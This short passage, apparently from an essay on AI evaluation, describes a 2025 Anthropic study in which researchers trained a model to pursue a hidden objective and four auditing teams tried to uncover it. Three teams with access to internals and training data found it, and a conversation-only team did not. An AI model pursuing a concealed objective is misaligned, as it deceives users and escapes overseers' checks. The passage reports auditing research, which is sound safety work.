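Researchers can also plant a hazard and see who finds it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them the objective. Three teams had access to the model's internal workings and training data, and all found the objective. The fourth could only converse with the model, as a customer would, and did not find it. Four teams and one planted objective provide only a rough measurement, but the result gives reviewers a reason to ask what access testers had before treating their failure to find a hazard as evidence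 that there is none.
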